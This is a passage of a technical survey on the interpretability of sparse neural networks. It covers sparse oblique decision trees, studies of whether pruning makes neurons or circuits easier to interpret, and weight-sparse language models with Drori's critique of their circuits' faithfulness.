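Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, keep the convolutional layers of an image classifier and train a decision tree to replace all the dense layers after them. An ordinary decision tree checks one feature at a time, which works badly when thousands of neurons each carry a little information. In a sparse *oblique* tree, each decision uses a weighted sum of several neurons, and the input goes right if the sum is at least zero and left if it is negative.

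The training algorithm starts with a complete tree and improves one decision at a time while keeping the rest fixed. For each training image that reaches a decision, it finds which branch would currently give the better result, then fits a sparse linear classifier to send each image to its better branch. An L1 penalty removes most of the neurons from each decision. If a decision loses all its neurons, it sends every image the same way, so the algorithm deletes it.

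Hada and colleagues tested this on VGG16, an image classifier, with 16 ImageNet classes and 8,192 neurons in the last convolutional layer:

| Classifier | Neurons used | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense layers | 8,192 | 6.79% |
| Most accurate tree | 4,423 | 7.62% |
| Tree they chose as a substitute | 1,366 | 7.90% |
| Sparser tree | 408 | 9.56% |

They call the sparser tree even more interpretable because it has exactly one leaf for each class. This judgement is about the tree's shape, and its individual decisions are still fairly complicated. With 16 leaves, the tree has 15 decisions, so its 408 neurons average at least 27 per decision.

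Similar error rates don't prove that the tree and the dense layers rely on the same neurons. Hada and colleagues tested this by using the tree to predict how the original network would respond to interventions. Suppose a decision in the tree uses the sum 2z1 + z2 − 3z3, where each z is a neuron's activation. ReLU activations are never negative, so the sum can't be positive if z1 and z2 are set to zero. Adding a small positive constant to z3 then makes the sum negative, which sends every image left. If the only leaf for "goldfish" is on the right, the tree can no longer predict goldfish.

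They then made the same changes to the activations in the original network, with its dense layers back in place. They report that the network usually responded like the tree, though nothing guarantees that it will. They could make the network never predict a given class, or predict that class for every image, by changing only about 10 to 40 neurons.

This is good evidence that small sets of neurons can control a class, but weaker evidence about how the network normally classifies images, because the changes can produce combinations of activations that no real image would. The method also depends on the bias in each decision being close to zero, as it was in their trees.

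### From the neurons back to the input

If we could read only the last layer of the toy network, we would know that A = 2h1 + h3 but not how h1 or h3 depend on the features. A ResNet-50 with a sparse last layer has the same problem, because dozens of dense layers lie between the pixels and the neurons in the last hidden layer.

The names for these neurons therefore come from other methods. For the class "quill", synthetic images suggested that the sparse layer used one neuron for a feather-like texture and another for a glass bottle in the background. The researchers also used LIME, which fits a simple model around an example to find the parts of an image or sentence that most affect a neuron. For images, they applied LIME to the ones that activated the neuron most strongly, so the results cover only the top of the neuron's activation range. If a name is wrong, the sparse layer still correctly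 shows which neurons decide the class, but a person who relies on the name gets a wrong explanation.

In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán try to fill part of this gap. They first make the trees easier to read by spreading the sparsity more evenly. Decisions near the top of a tree handle more images, so their total loss is larger and a fixed penalty has less effect on them. As a result, they keep more neurons than decisions further down. To correct this, they multiply each decision's penalty by a power of the number of training images that reach that decision.

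Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán then map each neuron's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect its activation. In a network that classifies pictures of clothing and accessories, one neuron that helps to separate shoes from bags has a receptive field covering an area where a shoe has a gap at the front and a bag has a corner. They also used what they learned about the neurons to edit a misclassified image so that the network classified it correctly. Editing the input tests the explanation, but a single image can't show how often the explanation holds. A receptive field also shows only which part of the image can affect a neuron, and many different patterns there could activate it.

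Høyheim and colleagues started with a sparse network and ran into the same limit when they put convolutional layers in front of it. Accuracy on the faces rose from 58.3% to 75.1%, but they define their paths only for ordinary layers, so the explanations in terms of pixels no longer applied. The network had become another dense one with a sparse last step. Weight-sparse transformers make every layer of a larger model sparse in an attempt to avoid this choice between accuracy and explanation.

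## Does pruning make neurons easier to interpret?

Pruning removes connections from a network but usually leaves most of its neurons in place. Researchers have compared pruned networks with the dense networks they started from to test whether the remaining neurons become easier to describe. In most of these comparisons, they did not. The reported improvements mostly concern heat maps of the input image, and it is unclear how much of the change came from pruning and how much from the training that followed.

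### Counting concept detectors

Frankle and Bau thought that the effect could go either way. Removing unnecessary weights might uncover a simpler function, or it might force the network to squeeze its concepts into fewer weights and so blur them. To find out, they counted interpretable neurons with a method called network dissection, which compares a neuron's activations with labels that people have given to the pixels of a large set of images. The labels cover colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each neuron (here, one convolutional filter), the method

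1. finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions,
2. enlarges the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks every pixel above that level, and
3. divides the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with a concept by the number that are either.

A neuron counts as interpretable if this overlap is above 0.05 for some concept, which is a low threshold. If a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000, and 200 pixels are in both groups, the overlap is 200/3,800, or about 0.053. The neuron then counts as a dog detector even though four fifths of the pixels it marks are outside the dogs. A polysemantic neuron can therefore pass easily. Like class selectivity, the overlap measures a neuron's response, not its effect.

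Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50 in rounds, removing 20% of the remaining weights each time and rewinding the rest to their values from early in training. They dissected 2,048 neurons in the last group of layers. In all three networks they trained, the number of interpretable neurons held steady until 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined gradually as accuracy began to fall. Removing the weights that the network could lose without losing accuracy apparently did not uncover any additional interpretable neurons.

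The number of interpretable neurons stayed steady, but only a little over half of the original ones kept their concept after pruning removed 89% of the weights. Nearly 80% were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept.

### A score that nearly random networks can pass

In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, by removing single weights, whole filters or input channels at many pruning rates. They measured interpretability with the automated Mechanistic Interpretability Score, which takes the images that activate a filter most and least and calculates how well visual similarity to them predicts the filter's response to other images. The correlation between pruning rate and score was 0.092, which von Rad and Seuffert treat as no relationship.

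This agrees with Frankle and Bau, but the score could easily miss a real effect of pruning. Networks that von Rad and Seuffert had pruned without retraining could score highly even with an accuracy of 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. They point out that a network that mostly distinguishes colours could have very predictable filters and still classify almost nothing correctly. The score was also low in the final layer, even though each neuron there stands for one class and the images that activate it most strongly ought to look alike.

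Von Rad and Seuffert's accuracy figures are more informative because they also retrained a dense GoogLeNet for 50 passes through the data. The original network was about 70.3% accurate. The best pruned and retrained network, with 60% of its weights removed, reached 72.3%, but the retrained dense network reached 72.1%, so further training accounts for about nine tenths of the apparent gain from pruning. With 80% of its weights removed, the pruned network reached 70.5%, slightly above the original but well below the retrained dense network. They report no interpretability score for the retrained dense network.

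### More modular weights

Pruning does have a measurable effect on the arrangement of the weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Unlike the communities that Watanabe and colleagues drew, these groups run across layers. An algorithm splits the network into 12 groups while trying to keep the following sum, the normalized cut, as low as possible:

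cut = Σ over groups of (connection strength leaving the group / total connection strength of the group's neurons)

Connection strength is the absolute size of a weight. In the toy network, one possible split puts x1, h1, h3 and A in one group and x2, x3, h2 and B in the other. x4 and C have no nonzero weights, so they are left out. Three weights of size 1 cross between the groups. Adding up the connection strengths of every member gives 15 for the first group and 11 for the second, so the cut is 3/15 + 3/11, or about 0.47.

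A sparse network is easier to split than a dense one, whatever it has learned, because it has fewer connections to cut. To control for this, Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the cut of the shuffled copies. Pruned networks made only of fully connected layers typically had a lower cut than their shuffled copies. In small convolutional networks, however, pruning gave no advantage over the shuffled copies.

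*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper by most of the same researchers, shows how much the result depends on the data. Every network trained on pictures of clothing had a lower cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies, as did two thirds of the digit classifiers but only 1 in 10 of the networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The paper describes even the successful cases as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

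The cut depends only on the weights, so a group could be well separated and still compute something nobody can describe, or contribute to every class. Testing whether modular weights are associated with simpler decisions requires measuring both in the same network.

### A dense control for a vision transformer

Zhang (2026) did this in *Sparse but Not Simpler* for DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes them through a series of blocks. Each block applies attention between the patches and a small network with one hidden layer, which has 3,072 neurons in this model.

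Zhang's main pruning method, Wanda, ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical activation it receives. Pruning was followed by recovery finetuning, which took two passes through the training images. A control network kept all its weights and went through the same finetuning. The table compares the four networks.

| Measure | Dense | Dense, finetuned | Pruned to 70% sparsity | Pruned to 90% sparsity |
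|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neuron discriminability | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Label entropy | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.80 |
| Circuit size, share of nodes | 15.0% | about 0.2 points above dense | 15.8% | 15.8% |

The modularity gap is the average cut of shuffled copies minus the cut of the real weights, so a larger gap means more modular weights. The gap doubled at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled at 90%, while finetuning alone did not change it. Most of the increase comes from *which* weights pruning removed. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, the gap at 70% was 0.33.

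The increase is smaller than it sounds because the cut is a sum over 12 groups. A gap of 1.03 means that the share of connection strength leaving a group is on average about 9 percentage points lower than in a shuffled copy, compared with about 2 points for the dense network. Small groups also count as much in the sum as large ones. In the pruned networks, about 40% of the groups each contain fewer than 1% of a block's nodes, and together these groups hold at most 1.5% of the nodes.

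### The same neurons against two baselines

Zhang scored the 50 neurons in the last block with the largest estimated effect on a class's logit. Discriminability is the probability that a neuron is more active on a random image of the class than on a random image of another class. If that probability was below 0.5, Zhang subtracted it from 1, so that a neuron that is reliably *less* active for the class also scores well. This correction matters because many of the neurons with the most influence on a class are less active when the class is present, like the "not-a-4" detectors in the drawn digit classifier. In the dense network, the average before the correction was only 0.351.

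Pruning to 70% gave the neurons a discriminability of 0.791, compared with 0.853 in the original network and 0.773 in the finetuned control. The control is the fair comparison because it holds finetuning constant, and it suggests that pruning helped slightly. This benefit did not appear in a second vision transformer, DeiT-B, where finetuning again lowered discriminability and pruning lowered it further.

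Label entropy measures how widely a neuron's responses spread over the 1,000 classes. An entropy of 3.23 corresponds to equal responses to about 25 classes, 3.40 to about 30, and 3.80 to about 45. Here too, finetuning alone accounts for the whole change at 70% sparsity. The neurons become clearly less specific only at 90% sparsity, where the network has also lost more than 20 points of accuracy.

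Without the control, a reader would conclude from these numbers that pruning had damaged the neurons. Finetuning also raised the network's average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89, which shifts any measure that depends on output probabilities.

### Comparing circuits at equal fidelity

Zhang's central test concerns class circuits, each of which reproduces the network's yes-or-no decision about one class when all nodes outside it are set to their average activations. The 74,160 nodes include the hidden neurons, the parts of each attention head and the values passed between them. The search for a circuit rewards agreement with the full network's decisions and penalises the number of nodes. Using these decisions instead of the true labels matters because a circuit trained on labels can learn to correct the network's mistakes.

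A less faithful circuit can be smaller, so sizes are comparable only between circuits that reproduce their networks equally well. Plain agreement is a poor measure of this. If a heavily pruned network recognises a class in only 20 of 100 images, an empty circuit that always answers "no" agrees with it 80% of the time. Zhang therefore used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

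For the empty circuit, chance agreement is also 80%, so κ = 0. For each class, Zhang found the lowest κ among the networks' circuits and trimmed the other circuits to the smallest size that still reached that κ. For example, the dense network's circuit for the American alligator had κ = 0.72 and the least faithful circuit had 0.68, so Zhang trimmed the dense circuit from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

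Averaged over 100 classes, the dense network's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes and the pruned network's contained 15.8%. In a separate comparison with the control, finetuning alone added 0.24 percentage points to circuit size, and pruning added another 0.58. These increases are small, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if pruning simplified decisions. In both networks, the average circuit has more than 11,000 nodes, which is far too many to read.

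The pruned circuits have about 3 times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%, but removing 70% of the weights at random would also leave any set of nodes with about 3 times fewer. As a share of the surviving weights, the circuits grew slightly, from 22.8% without pruning to 24.2% at 70% sparsity and 24.9% at 90%. Pruning also didn't make the circuits of different classes more separate. The core of nodes that nearly all classes share stayed about the same size relative to the circuits at 70% sparsity and grew by about a tenth at 90%.

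The finding that pruned circuits are *larger* is less secure than the finding that they are not smaller, for two reasons:

- Transformers contain a step called LayerNorm that rescales activations to a standard spread. If ablation removes most of the variation, LayerNorm amplifies the rest, and a few nodes can then stand in for many. Zhang capped this amplification at its level in the full network. Without the cap, pruned circuits came out slightly smaller than dense ones on average, though the difference could be chance.
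- Pruned networks are fragile. With a random 10% of nodes set to their averages, the dense network kept 76% of its accuracy, the finetuned network at 70% sparsity kept 50%, and the one at 90% kept 2%. A fragile network may need a larger circuit just to survive the ablation. When Zhang replaced nodes with their activations on other images instead of averages, one network pruned to 90% no longer had clearly larger circuits, but its counterpart at 70% still did.

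### Restoring the removed weights

A circuit's size means little if the search picked nodes that the class doesn't depend on. To check whether it had, Zhang pruned the dense network to 70% in one step, without finetuning, and then restored some of the removed weights for one class at a time. If the circuit contains the nodes the class depends on, restoring the weights between them should improve the network's performance on that class more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere.

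The network's accuracy on alligators fell from 92% to 48%, and restoring the alligator circuit returned it to 92%. Over all 100 classes, restoring each class's own circuit reversed 93% of the loss in log-probability, although the restored weights were 3.6% of those in the blocks' linear layers. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes reversed at most 42%. In a stricter test, Zhang compared circuit weights with weights outside the circuits, matched by layer and pruning score. Restoring the circuit weights reversed 94% of the loss, compared with 8% for the others.

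This is strong evidence that the dense circuits locate something real, but weaker evidence about single nodes. Two searches for the same circuit gave circuits of similar size, but only 65% of the nodes found by either search were found by both. A repeat search may therefore not give a node the same role, such as "belongs to the alligator circuit".

Zhang also lists limits of the study. Both models are DeiT transformers trained with labels on ImageNet, and Zhang pruned individual weights after training, so other architectures and networks trained sparse from the start may behave differently. The restoration test covers only the dense circuits. The uncertainty ranges include variation from the choice of classes but not from repeating the finetuning or the search, and that missing variation matters when the differences are less than one percentage point.

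### The case for moderate pruning

Two studies from 2025 report that light or moderate pruning can help. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes, resetting the surviving weights to their starting values after each round. They used plain gradients and Integrated Gradients to draw heat maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. With 10% to 20% of the weights removed, the maps concentrated on fewer pixels. Removing the highest-ranked pixels also lowered accuracy more steeply than in the unpruned network, which they interpret as a sign that the maps were more faithful. This effect was largest at 20% pruning for plain gradients and at 50% to 70% for Integrated Gradients.

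Suwal and colleagues also extracted recurring visual patterns, or concepts, from the network's activations for the class "parachute". In the unpruned network, the most important concepts showed bright canopies against the sky. Light pruning preserved these patterns, but at 30% pruning and above they were mixed with water, fabric folds and unrelated textures. Pruning therefore did not make the concepts more coherent, though the researchers judged this by eye and for only one class.

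Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured how much of a heat map falls on the object by comparing the map with the object's outline. They found "sweet spots", sparsity levels at which accuracy and map scores both improved, at 15% for ResNet18 and 25.8% for ResNet50. One of their two transformers had a partial sweet spot at 50%, and the other had none. They conclude that pruning generally makes interpretability worse, with exceptions.

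Neither study reports a dense control with the same retraining. This matters more for Cassano and colleagues, who continued from the current weights and repeated the full training schedule after every round of pruning. Their networks at the sweet spots had therefore been trained for at least one more full schedule than the dense networks, and for GoogLeNet extra training explained most of the gain in accuracy. Suwal and colleagues reset the weights, so training doesn't build up from round to round in the same way. Their study would benefit more from repeated runs, because its accuracies vary by one or two points between pruning levels with no clear trend, and small differences between heat maps could also be due to chance. Frankle and Bau's result is fairly robust to both problems, since they also rewound the weights each time and saw the same pattern in three networks.

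The scores used to judge heat maps may also mislead when comparing pruned and dense networks. In Zhang's experiments, removing the pixels that a heat map ranked highest lowered accuracy more in pruned networks than in the dense one, which would normally suggest a better map. But removing pixels in random order also lowered accuracy more. The map's advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 in the dense network to 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%. A steep fall in accuracy may therefore mean only that the network is sensitive to missing pixels. Suwal and colleagues filled in removed pixels more gently, but they compared their curves with those of the unpruned network, which doesn't rule out the same explanation.

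Cassano and colleagues' measure avoids the fragility problem but gives higher scores to maps that match what a person would look at. If a network recognises a fish by the hands holding it, a map that faithfully highlights the hands would score badly.

### Dead neurons

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) report a "catastrophic" collapse of interpretability in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*. Their experiments restrict activations, not weights. They attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 neurons to an image model and let only the k most active neurons respond to each image, lowering k from 500 to 50 during training. The images came from two artificial datasets, dSprites (simple black-and-white shapes) and Shapes3D (coloured objects in a room).

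By the end, 34.4% of the neurons were dead on dSprites and 62.7% on Shapes3D, meaning they responded to fewer than 1 in 1,000 images. When an L1 penalty on the activations replaced the fixed limit, 41.7% and 90.6% were dead. Another 100 passes through the data revived almost none of the dead neurons on dSprites and only about 3% of the total on Shapes3D. The model reconstructed its input images equally well throughout.

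Roy and colleagues also counted specialised neurons, those that carry a lot of information about one known property of the image, such as shape or wall colour. On Shapes3D the number fell from 905 to 328, mostly because the number of living neurons also fell, from about 7,800 to about 3,060. The specialised share of living neurons hardly changed, going from 11.6% to 10.7%. For dSprites, the paper gives both 1,188 and 328 as the final count. The later experiments start from 1,188, which is also the count given for k = 500, so the reported fall on that dataset may be a mistake in a table.

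Removing weights does not always kill neurons in this way. Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, trained small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart and deleted 95% of the weights in one step. In the three networks checked, with 12, 16 and 24 hidden neurons, no neurons were dead afterwards. This is not very surprising, because keeping 5% of the weights still leaves each neuron connected to about 39 of its 784 input pixels on average. Kumar did not retrain the networks, so any change would have been due to pruning alone. The heat maps for the digits 4 and 9 looked much the same before and after, which suggests that pruning preserved what the network was doing without making it clearer.

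### What pruning changes and what it leaves alone

Most of these results make sense if pruning simplifies a neuron's connections but barely changes its behaviour. For example, in the neuron ReLU(2x1 − x2 + 0.05x3), with inputs between 0 and 1, pruning the smallest weight reduces the number of input features from three to two but changes the activation by at most 0.05. The neuron still responds to the same inputs and helps the same classes. Magnitude pruning and Wanda choose weights whose removal should do little damage, and recovery finetuning then repairs much of that damage. A pruning method that works well should therefore leave most neurons about as easy to interpret as before.

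Pruning almost automatically improves measures based on weights, such as modularity or the number of weights in a circuit. There is little reason to expect it to improve measures based on activations, such as network dissection, discriminability or the number of nodes in a circuit. Heat maps are an intermediate case, because they also change with the network's confidence and fragility.

Shorter descriptions are still useful if they are short enough to read. Heavy pruning of the later layers made them short enough in the drawn digit classifier. In DeiT-III, each hidden neuron in a block has 768 incoming weights, and Wanda leaves about 230 of them at 70% sparsity and 77 at 90%. A list of 230 weights is too long for anyone to make sense of, and at 90% sparsity the network has lost a quarter of its accuracy.

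Zhang's explanation is that pruning removes weights from a calculation that dense training has already organised, whereas training with sparse weights can organise the calculation around the sparsity. This would explain why language models trained sparse do have smaller circuits. Frankle and Bau's networks were trained almost from the start with most of their weights fixed at zero, and they still gained no concept detectors. They are only a partial test of the idea, because the pattern of zeros came from a trained dense network and nobody measured the networks' circuits.

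## Do sparse language models have readable neurons and connections?

The main evidence on training with sparse weights comes from language models.

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model gives each token in its vocabulary a logit for coming next. The input features are the earlier tokens. Both kinds of role are harder to state here because there are thousands of classes and a feature has no fixed place in the input. For example, the quotation mark that opened a string may be three tokens back or two hundred.

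The neurons of a transformer also don't connect directly to one another. At each position in the text, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, whose entries are called channels. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. A neuron's incoming weights therefore connect it to channels, and each of these channels has to be described before the neuron's inputs can be interpreted.

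Gao and colleagues avoided the problem of too many classes by writing 20 small tasks about Python code, most of which are a choice between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another is to choose between one closing bracket and two. When there are only two continuations, a neuron's class role reduces to its effect on the difference between their logits.

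### Training with most weights at zero

Most of Gao and colleagues' models have 8 layers, 2,048 residual channels and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. The number of nonzero weights falls steadily during the first half of training and then stays at its target. After every update, training keeps only the largest weights, so a weight at zero can return if an update makes it large enough. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, to reduce the number of dead neurons. The team is no longer sure it would include this minimum, partly because it may keep useless neurons alive.

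The model includes a deliberately dense table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone. Anyone can look up an entry in it, and because of it the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens commonly follow which.

### Finding a circuit with a learned mask

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues freeze the trained model and learn a mask over its nodes, which here include neurons, attention channels and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Every node gets a trainable number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive the node works normally, and otherwise its average activation replaces it on every prompt and at every position. Training minimises

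task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets the price of a node. To train these on/off switches, the method borrows the slope of a smooth curve. Afterwards it adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target loss, and rescales the logits, a step the researchers are unsure is justified. They also tune the settings of the search separately for each model and task, which takes 256 pruning runs each time.

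Circuits found this way were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary text. Making a model sparser shrank its circuits further but made it worse at predicting text. Making the model larger improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### How one model closes a string

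The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to follow by hand. It contains two neurons in the first layer and one attention head in a later layer. An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can look at. It compares the query with the keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The circuit works as follows:

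1. The model represents single and double quotation marks in separate channels.
2. The two neurons turn these into two signals. One is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
3. The attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position.
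4. A positive result raises the logit of the double closing mark, and a negative result raises that of the single one.

As an invented example, suppose the text so far has ten tokens, the key is 4 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere, and the query is 1. Softmax then gives the opening mark e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9), or about 86% of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for other tokens, the head outputs 0.86 or −0.86, regardless of where the opening mark was or what the other nine tokens are.

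The query seems to be the same at every position, and Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing it at a constant throughout the general training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. The constant therefore preserves a little over four fifths of the head's contribution. The whole circuit can do the task with everything else ablated, and ablating the circuit badly damages the full model's performance on the task.

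The circuit for counting brackets is messier, but it led to a better test. One channel represents how deeply nested a list is, which the model computes as an average over the preceding text. Longer text can dilute this average. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, which the model could mistake for a shallower list. When Gao and colleagues made nested lists very long, the model wrongly closed them with a single bracket. Extra brackets in a code comment before a flat list caused the opposite mistake. Dense models of similar ability made the same kind of error. The description of the circuit is much more convincing because it predicted mistakes nobody had seen, rather than only fitting the examples it came from.

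Their description of this circuit covers 6 channels with 283 connections, less than a fifth of the circuit's total. It leaves out another 59 attention channels and neurons with 1,217 connections. The omitted parts seem mostly to amplify existing signals. When the researchers replaced one of them with a rescaled copy of an earlier signal, the loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed it.

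### Cost, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered irregularly through a block barely reduce the time this takes. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build a leading language model this way. In a short post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers writes that having to train a new model is a downside, but one they accept because the resulting circuits are so clean.

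If sparse models are only useful for study, it matters whether dense models work in the same way. Gao and colleagues approached this with bridges, which are trained translators between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse model at the same layer. Besides the usual loss, the training rewards three things:

- translated activations match the other model's real ones, in both directions;
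- the later layers of the sparse model, given translated dense activations, make the dense model's predictions; and
- the later layers of the dense model do the same with translated sparse activations.

A change to one readable channel in the sparse model then corresponds to a change spread over many channels in the dense one. The researchers took a prompt with a double-quoted string and shifted the sparse model's quote-type channel towards its value for a single-quoted string. When they applied the translated change to the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second channel marks lines of code that should end in a colon, and shifting it had a weaker effect in the expected direction. The researchers tested two hand-picked channels, using a sparse model trained to imitate the dense one, so the results show that the translation can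 work but not how often it does.

### Drori's objection

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one in two of the three tasks, and two of them did in the third. Drori measured circuit size in nodes rather than weights, so the result isn't just a by-product of sparsity. The circuits also looked readable, but four checks suggested that they did not describe what the models were doing.

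In the first, Drori replaced a sensible task with a nonsensical one. After a phrase like "when leo ran to the beach", the circuit had to continue with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to have learned such a rule. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. This result implies that the search can also build the wrong circuit for a rule the model does follow.

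The circuit for "he" and "she" is missing a step from the full model, where an attention head attends mainly to the name. In the circuit, the same head attends equally to all tokens, but it still works because its remaining values are close to zero except at names.

Some nodes also had different roles in the circuit than in the full model, so interpreting them from the circuit alone would misdescribe the full model. One had negative activations for female names in the circuit but positive activations for male names in the full model. Another separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

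The last check used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". If the two people always have opposite genders, a circuit can choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or taking the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the search 100 times on such sentences, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the opposite-gender rule and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of the same-gender sentences right, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

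Part of the explanation is that ablation shrinks LayerNorm's divisor, the overall size of the activations, and so amplifies whatever remains. Suppose that 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, and the divisor is 20. The normalised signal is 10/20 = 0.5. If a circuit keeps only one of these nodes, its signal before normalisation is 0.5. If removing everything else shrinks the divisor to 1, the normalised signal is again 0.5, and one node appears to have the same effect as all 20. With the divisor held at 20, the result would be 0.025. When Drori held the divisors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. In one model they also handled same-gender sentences better, but in a smaller model they did worse, so normalisation can't be the whole problem.

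A commenter on the post suggests a broader cause, which is that a search with enough nodes to choose from can find a set whose removal has effects that happen to cancel out in the way the task requires. The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit passes only if it works for the worst choice.

Gao and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by stricter standards, but argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because unnatural activations should harm a model more often than they help it. That is reasonable for a random ablation, but the mask comes from a long search for the ablation that does the least harm, and such a search will find the exceptions where unnatural activations help.

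Drori's results don't directly refute the published circuits. Drori replaced nodes with zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, and says that averages might have given more faithful ones, though this would take about 100 nodes for "he" and "she". Another commenter had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. Zhang found the same amplification in vision transformers while using averages, so it isn't specific to zeros. The bracket circuit is the easiest to defend, because the full model made the predicted mistakes with nothing ablated. The factor of 16 is harder to defend until someone measures it again with a search that penalises unfaithful circuits. Drori criticises the search and makes no claim against sparse training itself.

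### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid the search by leaving the whole model in place and removing a single weight. They pass the affected passages to another language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. Two checks then score each guess. In both, the weight is zero except at chosen positions:

- recovery = the share of the lost performance that returns when the weight works only where the description applies
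- inverse = the share that returns when it works only where the description does *not* apply

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.9, and a weight passes if it scores at least 0.75. The description must also apply to no more than half of all positions. A random description that covers half the text would score about 0.5.

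They sampled nonzero weights in four models, from the layers that contain the neurons. The last column counts only weights whose descriptions reliably held up over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
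| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns.)

Drori's pair gives the fairest comparison because both models were trained on the same stories. But they differ in more than sparsity, since Drori's dense model has 128 residual channels and the sparse models have at least 1,024. The percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, but the four models ranked in the same order with every writer tested. Among the sparse weights with the largest effects, about a quarter passed reliably.

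Descriptions of a neuron's incoming weights can add detail to its input role. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and the descriptions of its nine nonzero incoming weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Among its 20 most influential incoming weights, six raise its activation for such verbs, while three lower it for verbs of thought such as "believed". Describing this neuron only as responding to verbs of speech is accurate, but omits the weights that help exclude similar verbs.

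Most of the descriptions are simple tests of one token or its neighbours, but some weights need more context. For one weight in the circuit for quotation marks, the best description based on the current token alone scored −0.98, because the same mark can open or close a string. The best description using up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83. Weights that depend on meaning, or on tokens further back, would fail this test even if a person could describe them easily, so the percentages may be too low.

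### Factorising an existing model

Both studies of sparse models depend on expensive special training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an ordinary dense model instead and replace each weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A × B

A new layer of "bottleneck units" sits between A and B. Each unit reads from the few inputs that have nonzero weights in its column of A and writes to the few outputs that have nonzero weights in its row of B. For example, if ten inputs affect ten outputs in fixed proportions, one unit with 20 connections can replace 100 weights.

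For a fixed number of nonzero weights, the method minimises the average squared difference between h × W and h × A × B over activations h from real text, so the approximation is best for the inputs the model receives. It improves A and B in turn, keeping only the largest entries each time.

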